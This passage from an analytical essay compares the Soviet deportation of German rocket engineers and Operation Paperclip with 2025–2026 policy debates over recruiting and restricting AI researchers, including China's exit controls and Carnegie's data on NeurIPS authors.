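The Soviets had good reason to fear what the specialists might reveal. The same thesis describes how the British questioned prisoners of war returning from the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and learned the locations of atomic plants, aircraft factories and rocket centres. Engineers from a missile institute knew far more than most prisoners of war, and American intelligence officers questioned Gröttrup at length once he reached West Germany. The Soviets had therefore kept holding the specialists to deny their knowledge to the West,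 even after they stopped making much use of it themselves.

### Operation Paperclip

The American programme began in July 1945 as Operation Overcast, with the stated aim of shortening the war against Japan. President Truman approved a larger version, Paperclip, in September 1946, seven weeks before the Soviet deportation. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, counts 642 foreign specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes by the end of 1952. By Uhl's figures, the Soviet operation of October 1946 took about four times as many people, though many of them were skilled workers. The usual Paperclip total of more than 1,600 also covers later arrivals. National Geographic puts the total at 1,500 and says that similar programmes continued until 1962.

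The United States wanted both to use the specialists and to keep them from the Soviet Union, and the second aim became more important as relations between the two countries worsened. Hagmann describes a secret memorandum of 1949 that listed Austrian scientists, including Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs". The second aim may also explain why the Americans brought over some people they had no job for. Editha Karl-Kroupa, an expert on the chemistry of radium, arrived in June 1953. Most government laboratories did not want her or expected trouble over her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than 20 companies before Monsanto hired her, and she started work in January 1954.

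Paperclip recruits generally had a choice about going. In August 1945 the US Army offered the rocket engineers one-year contracts, and 127 accepted. Some scientists in other fields declined invitations because they wanted to help rebuild German research. The Soviets put whole families on the trains, whereas the first rocket engineers to go to the United States travelled without theirs. The army housed those families in Bavaria until they could follow.

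The recruits were not free immigrants at first. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who joined the US Army Signal Corps in 1947, arrived without a valid visa and lived in military custody. An officer reported regularly on his behaviour, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949 an escort took him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter the United States legally. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954, and he ended his career in charge of a laboratory with 400 staff.

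The Americans also let their recruits leave for industry or return to Europe, which the Soviet authorities did not allow the deportees to do. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, asked to be released from the Signal Corps in 1952 because industry paid better. Seven years later, at the Sprague Electric Company, he patented a way of electrically isolating components on a single piece of semiconductor, an important step towards the integrated circuit. Thirty-six of the 260 men the US Air Force had brought over by 1952 returned to Germany.

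Paperclip officials also hid the Nazi records of some recruits. Truman's policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, though Hagmann notes that party membership alone did not disqualify an applicant. Officials evaded this rule by rewriting damaging security reports. Von Braun had been an SS officer. Arthur Rudolph had asked for concentration-camp prisoners to build the V-2, yet he received NASA's highest medal in 1969. In 1984 he gave up his American citizenship and left the country under threat of prosecution.

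The Soviet ministries were no stricter than the Americans about Nazi ties. Trade-union officials complained about "fascists" among the Germans, and in April 1948 some Germans at an armaments factory celebrated Hitler's birthday. But Mick finds that the ministries cared only about research results.

### Pressure in the Western programmes

The Western powers also moved people under orders. In June 1945, shortly before the Red Army took over Saxony and Thuringia, American officers told scientists and engineers there to report with their families and whatever luggage they could carry. One order, in Bitterfeld, gave a single day's notice. By 1947 the evacuation had covered an estimated 1,800 specialists and 3,700 relatives, nearly as many as the Soviets took in October 1946.

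The evacuees at least stayed in Germany, but the Americans put most of them in country villages without laboratories, paid them a stipend and made them report to the police twice a week. This kept their expertise from the Soviets but made almost no use of it. Hagmann describes 400 scientists from Jena whom the US Army settled with their families in the town of Heidenheim. Only a few ever received job offers from the United States. The town's mayor, the nuclear physicist Werner Kliefoth, wrote in 1947 that Germany could rebuild dismantled factories but could not replace lost scientific talent.

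Britain's Operation Surgeon had similar aims in aviation. British officials wanted to use German aeronautical experts and keep them out of Soviet hands, and they drew up a list of about 1,500 people to remove from Germany whether or not they wanted to go. Britain employed far fewer. Trade unions objected to foreign labour while former soldiers were looking for work, and many influential people wanted to take what the Germans knew and send them home, an approach popularly described as "squeeze like a lemon". Soviet policy towards the rocket engineers was much the same.

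### Gröttrup and von Braun

The post-war careers of Gröttrup and von Braun are the usual illustration of the difference between the two programmes.

| Year | Gröttrup | Von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Joins the Soviets in Thuringia | Goes to the United States on a one-year contract |
| 1946 | Directs several thousand Germans at the Zentralwerke until the deportation | Helps the US Army launch captured V-2s |
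| 1947–49 | Designs missiles that the Soviets do not build | Remains an army consultant at Fort Bliss, Texas |
| 1950 | Resigns as head of the German group | Moves to Huntsville, Alabama, with over 130 colleagues to develop missiles |
| 1953 | Returns to Germany | Leads work on the Redstone missile |
| 1958 | Works in West German industry | His team helps launch the first American satellite |
| 1960 | Still in West German industry | Directs NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which develops the Saturn V moon rocket |

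In 1946 Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did, and he seemed to have made the better choice. The Soviet leadership had decided that missiles were important and was spending heavily on them, while the United States wanted German knowledge but had no programme for developing it further. By 1950 the two men's positions had reversed. The US Army gave von Braun's group a missile to develop, while Soviet officials were asking Gröttrup for designs they did not intend to let him build.

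After Gröttrup's return, the Americans again offered him a job, but he still did not want to join von Braun, and his wife, Irmgard, refused to leave Germany a second time. He stayed and had a successful career in electronics.

### Does consent explain the results?

The two groups of German specialists were unequal from the beginning, so the willingness of one and the captivity of the other do not fully explain why the United States got a moon rocket and the Soviet Union got only drawings. More than 500 leading German rocket engineers had surrendered to the Americans. Few of the Germans on Gorodomlya had worked at Peenemünde. They were able engineers, as the G-4 showed, but they had never built a large missile together.

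The Soviet Union also had less need for a German chief designer than the United States did. Korolev and Glushko had worked on rockets since before the war, and neither wanted a rival. Even if Gröttrup had moved to Moscow by choice, he would have had to compete with Korolev for the same factories and test range. Von Braun had no such competitor in the US Army's missile programme.

The order of events is also evidence against a simple explanation based on consent. The ministry planned the Germans' isolation before the deportation, and Korolev's deputy argued against the G-1 in September 1947, when most of the Germans were still trying hard. Poor effort therefore cannot have been the original reason for shutting them out. More likely, being shut out and disappointed in their hope of release caused much of the later decline in effort. When Ustinov asked for the G-4 in 1949, the group produced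 a remarkable design within months, even though some members had been holding back for a year or more.

The specialists who went to America had agreed to go, but they didn't produce much until they had something to build. Von Braun's team spent nearly five years in Texas before the army gave it a major missile project.

Many of these engineers had worked willingly and inventively for Hitler's government, which gave them money, status and a say in their projects, so working for a dictatorship was not the obstacle either. Korolev and Glushko had been prisoners under Stalin and still led the Soviet missile programme. Mick argues that Soviet experts had patriotic or ideological reasons to work and at least some part in setting technical goals. The Germans had neither, and the Soviet authorities made no effort to integrate them.

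The Soviet Union reached orbit first, launching Sputnik almost four years after Gröttrup went home. Von Braun's team helped the United States respond with Explorer 1 the following winter.

Consent probably mattered most in the long term. The Soviets could copy the V-2 in about two years with the help of people who wanted to leave, but they had much less chance of getting twenty years of new work from them. Of the first sixteen specialists who took the oath of allegiance at the Signal Corps laboratory in New Jersey, eleven were still there two decades later. Those recruits had agreed to come, but they also had citizenship, ordinary careers and the right to resign, so it is hard to say how much consent alone contributed to their staying.

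## The precedent in arguments about AI talent, 2025 and 2026

Writers on AI policy who want a precedent for recruiting foreign researchers usually choose Operation Paperclip. They seldom name the Soviet operation, and when they allude to it they sometimes leave out the coercion. International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* describes Americans and Soviets "enticing" German engineers in the twentieth century, which fits Soviet recruitment at Bleicherode in 1945 but not the forced removals by train in October 1946.

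Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, cites both programmes and is franker about the coercion. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, published the essay on the security-policy site War on the Rocks on 13 January 2025. It argues that a few talented people have always had a disproportionate part in technological change, and that governments have acted accordingly. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a nuclear bomb. In 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's nuclear work. Rehman places Paperclip in this history, along with an unnamed Soviet operation that put "about three thousand" German specialists on trains. (That figure matches historians' totals for 1945 to 1947 better than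 the number taken in October 1946.)

Rehman concludes from this that the United States should preserve its own AI talent, capture foreign talent and target the talent of adversaries. Most of the proposals concern immigration, such as green cards for foreign students who finish science doctorates at American universities. But Rehman also favours banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies, and wants to revive some of Paperclip's "competitive ruthlessness". Rehman suggests that American officials might have to return to darker methods, including those of the Heisenberg plot, if a rival were clearly winning the race to artificial general intelligence.

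The examples show that governments believed a few individuals were important, but not that the governments were right. Berg let Heisenberg live, and the Allies later learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb even though it had one of the world's best physicists. The Soviet case fits Rehman's argument even less well, because the Soviets copied the V-2 without von Braun or most of his senior colleagues, and a Soviet team then built the R-7.

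Rehman's best example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at Caltech whom American officials wrongly accused of espionage. They kept him in the country for about five years, by most accounts so that his knowledge would go out of date, and expelled him in 1955. Qian then founded China's missile programme. The delay did little good, because China needed someone who could train engineers and organise a programme more than it needed the latest American designs.

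### Project Paperclip 2.0

Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a more modest proposal in rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*. The US government would set up an Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department. Research centres and defence laboratories would identify foreign scientists who seemed likely to make important contributions in AI, quantum computing or semiconductors, and scouts would approach those who passed a security check. Congress would reserve 80 green cards a year for the scientists and provide others for their families. Some of the work could start without a new law, because the Defense Department already has 100 special visas for researchers on its joint projects and in recent years has used only about 30 per cent of them.

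Neufeld claims that a few "superstar talents" can decide which country leads a field, and that a country becomes less competitive when a rival denies it a few top minds. The main modern example is Erdal Arikan, who took a doctorate at MIT, returned to Turkey and invented polar codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data. Huawei used polar codes in 5G. Neufeld argues that the United States could have denied China its lead in 5G by recruiting Arikan.

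This is doubtful. Arikan published polar codes in an open journal in 2009, more than twenty years after going home, and Huawei's engineers could have read the paper even if he had written it in the United States. The 5G standard also uses polar codes only for control signals, while the data relies on a different family of codes that began at MIT around 1960. And a talent office in the 1980s would have had to choose Arikan as a young engineer, two decades before his invention.

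Neufeld's second example is the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which offered visas to as many as 750 weapons experts and other scientists from the former Soviet Union. It is more plausible here that recruitment kept talent from hostile states, because the Soviet state that had employed the scientists had collapsed and some badly needed work. Nobody can say how many would otherwise have gone to a hostile state. Leading AI researchers in 2026, by contrast, have several rich employers competing for them.

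Paperclip, the third example, supports only half of Neufeld's claim. Von Braun's team led the development of the Saturn V. But although the Americans had also kept nearly all the leaders of the V-2 programme from the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union still launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite.

Neufeld's proposal is stronger than the examples used to support it. Neufeld wants the office to help recruits find jobs, housing and schools, and warns that heavy-handed counterintelligence could put them off by creating a "culture of suspicion". The Paperclip recruits who stayed for decades had ordinary careers and could bring their families, so these practical details probably matter more than the analogy with the space race.

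### China's exit controls

Neither proposal involves removing researchers by force. Coercion today mostly consists of exit controls, which are rules or pressure that stop a state's own experts from travelling or working abroad without permission. China has the most extensive reported controls on AI researchers.

China's travel restrictions on AI staff began informally. In March 2025 the authorities advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. At about the same time, staff at DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just surprised American competitors, started handing over their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers collect the passports on the grounds that staff may have access to state or commercial secrets. Some employers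 present this as company policy and others as government guidance.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls had spread to other private firms, including Alibaba. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work that the government considers strategically important now need official approval before going abroad. The information came from unnamed sources. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that academics and managers of state companies have faced similar limits for years, but that extending them to private AI firms is new. It is unclear whether officials choose people by seniority or by role.

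Published rules followed in State Council Order No. 837, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It is the first State Council regulation to cover Chinese investment abroad comprehensively, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Article 13 bars companies that cannot legally export a technology from getting round the prohibition by relocating technical staff, giving guidance across borders or arranging training overseas, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Some investors had treated these methods as a legal grey area. The article restricts what investors may do with their staff but does not forbid all engineers from taking foreign jobs.

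Under border rules in force since 15 September, China can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). In response to public concern, Chinese internet regulators said the rules were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, calls the powers a "wide remit" and points out that outsiders will learn how far they go only from actual cases.

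On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, makes clear that this was not a blanket ban. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it affects. A relative who stays at home presumably gives a travelling executive a reason to come back.

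### Holding experts and seizing them

The Soviet Union took foreigners from a country it occupied, while China is restricting its own citizens. China has ordinary legal authority over them, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, including one's own. The difference in working conditions is at least as important. A DeepSeek engineer without a passport still has colleagues, current projects and a career, while the Germans on Gorodomlya had little contact with current Soviet work. Mick found that many of the Germans stopped offering ideas because the Soviets had reason to keep useful experts.

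The German case is poor evidence that exit controls ruin creative work, because Soviet engineers could not freely emigrate either, and they built the R-7. China's policy has more in common with the Soviet decision to delay the Germans' return, since both were meant to keep technical knowledge from a rival. But China is still making full use of the people it holds.

The security argument for such controls is that an engineer can take know-how out of the country without taking any documents. Chinese officials also worry that American firms will buy the companies that employ these engineers. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and barred the co-founders from leaving China. According to The Next Web, another motive is fear that the United States might detain an executive as diplomatic leverage.

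Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, accepts that the controls may help China keep important people but argues against copying them. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Yen writes that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became scientific centres because talented people could come, work and leave. People who expect to lose the right to leave may not come. Yen prefers better research funding and, where the public has paid for training, conditions such as repayment clauses or a cooling-off period before a researcher joins a competitor.

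Yen also writes that no prominent researcher is publicly known to have moved from a Western AI company to a Chinese one, but KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher, left OpenAI for Tencent. Rehman's proposed ban on working for Chinese companies would have stopped a US citizen from making that move. The ban would also be an exit control, though narrower than China's.

The controls may also undermine China's recruitment of foreign researchers, who can read about the passport restrictions too. Over the past two years the Chinese government has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants to foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). At home, the policy could push ambitious people to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються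 витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. People who might have gone abroad for a few years and returned would then have a reason to leave before officials took an interest in them.

### Where AI researchers go

The best recent figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026. The study covers people with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and the study traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the site where authors submit their papers. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.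 Carnegie defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

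China's lead comes almost entirely from its own graduates. If 57 per cent of the group took a first degree in China and 69 per cent of those work there, these graduates account for about 39 of China's 41 percentage points. If 13 per cent took a first degree in the United States and 89 per cent of those work there, they account for less than 12 of its 34 points, so about two-thirds of the elite researchers in the United States took their first degrees elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, had already concluded that American strength in AI was built on Chinese talent.

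The last row of the table compares where two groups of people were working in 2025. It does not measure how many moved that year, and it leaves out returnees. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California, then went home, counts as a Chinese-origin researcher in China. Reports in October 2026 nevertheless treated the row as a count of moves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had made the reverse move.

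Carnegie attributes the rise in Chinese retention to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Most of the exit controls came later, so they cannot explain the rise. Ma has said that in keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks", and these figures are consistent with that. However, the sample probably under-represents companies that publish little of their best work, and many of the researchers chose where to study years before the latest American restrictions on visas and research funding.

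In a 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty of the researchers had worked or studied in the United States. They were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China. Among researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

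That last figure is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China. The 145 authors with no foreign affiliation are better evidence about whether the United States could keep talent from DeepSeek. Neither a recruitment drive at American universities nor a stricter American visa policy would have affected their training. The United States could still try to hire them, but it could no longer deny DeepSeek a workforce by targeting a few people.

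### How far 1946 resembles the AI race

The best argument for the comparison is that both groups have tacit knowledge. Schott's glassmakers knew how to judge a melt, and an experienced AI engineer may know which small experiment predicts how a large model will behave, or why a long training run is going wrong. This is hard to learn from papers, which seldom describe failed attempts. *The New frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Singapore institute, named as Li, who expects founders and top scientists to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. If so, a policy focused on a few stars could miss much of the loss.

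There is also some evidence that small groups matter. Thirty-one people appear on all seven DeepSeek papers, and they presumably know more about how the models came to work than any document records. Ten of them have never had an affiliation outside China. But 325 other people contributed, and the German rocket engineers were least useful when they were cut off from the wider organisation.

No government today has the opportunity the Soviets had in 1946. The Soviet army controlled the streets, railways and telephones in the zone where the specialists lived, and the specialists had few other places to work. A government might abduct a handful of AI researchers, a danger Rehman takes seriously, but it would have to invade the country to remove a laboratory's staff and their belongings in one night.

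Captured AI researchers would also need computing power, much as Gröttrup's team needed a factory and a test range, without which its designs stayed on paper. But the Soviets could ship Zeiss's machine tools east along with the people who used them, whereas a modern AI developer needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States restricts for export to China. Rehman considers talent "far more consequential" than computing power, but the rocket engineers' experience suggests that talent is worth much less without equipment.

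The biggest difference is that much of an AI laboratory's work exists in files. A trained model consists of code and weights, the numbers learned in training, which can be copied in minutes. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without help from its makers. The Soviets needed German engineers partly because important V-2 documents were missing and each rocket had to be built by hand. DeepSeek publishes weights, so controls on its staff protect only what the company has not released.

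Model weights do not contain instructions for training a better model, so people who know how to do that remain valuable. Still, a government that wanted to steal AI technology would probably start with the weights. It could also query a competitor's model many times and train its own on the answers. China and the United States have each accused the other of taking model capabilities.

### Will researchers stay scarce?

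All these arguments depend on good AI researchers remaining hard to replace. They would become easier to replace if AI systems took over most AI research.

If that happened within a few years, a talent office that still needs an act of Congress might receive its first recruits at about the time AI could do their jobs. Computing power and model weights would then matter more than where researchers live and work. Briefly before then, people who can build such systems could become even more valuable, which might tempt governments to tighten exit controls just as the long-term reason for them was disappearing.

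Automation could also be uneven. AI might take over coding and experiments whose results a computer can check, while people still decide which problems are worth working on. Governments would then have reason to keep competing for the researchers with the best judgement.
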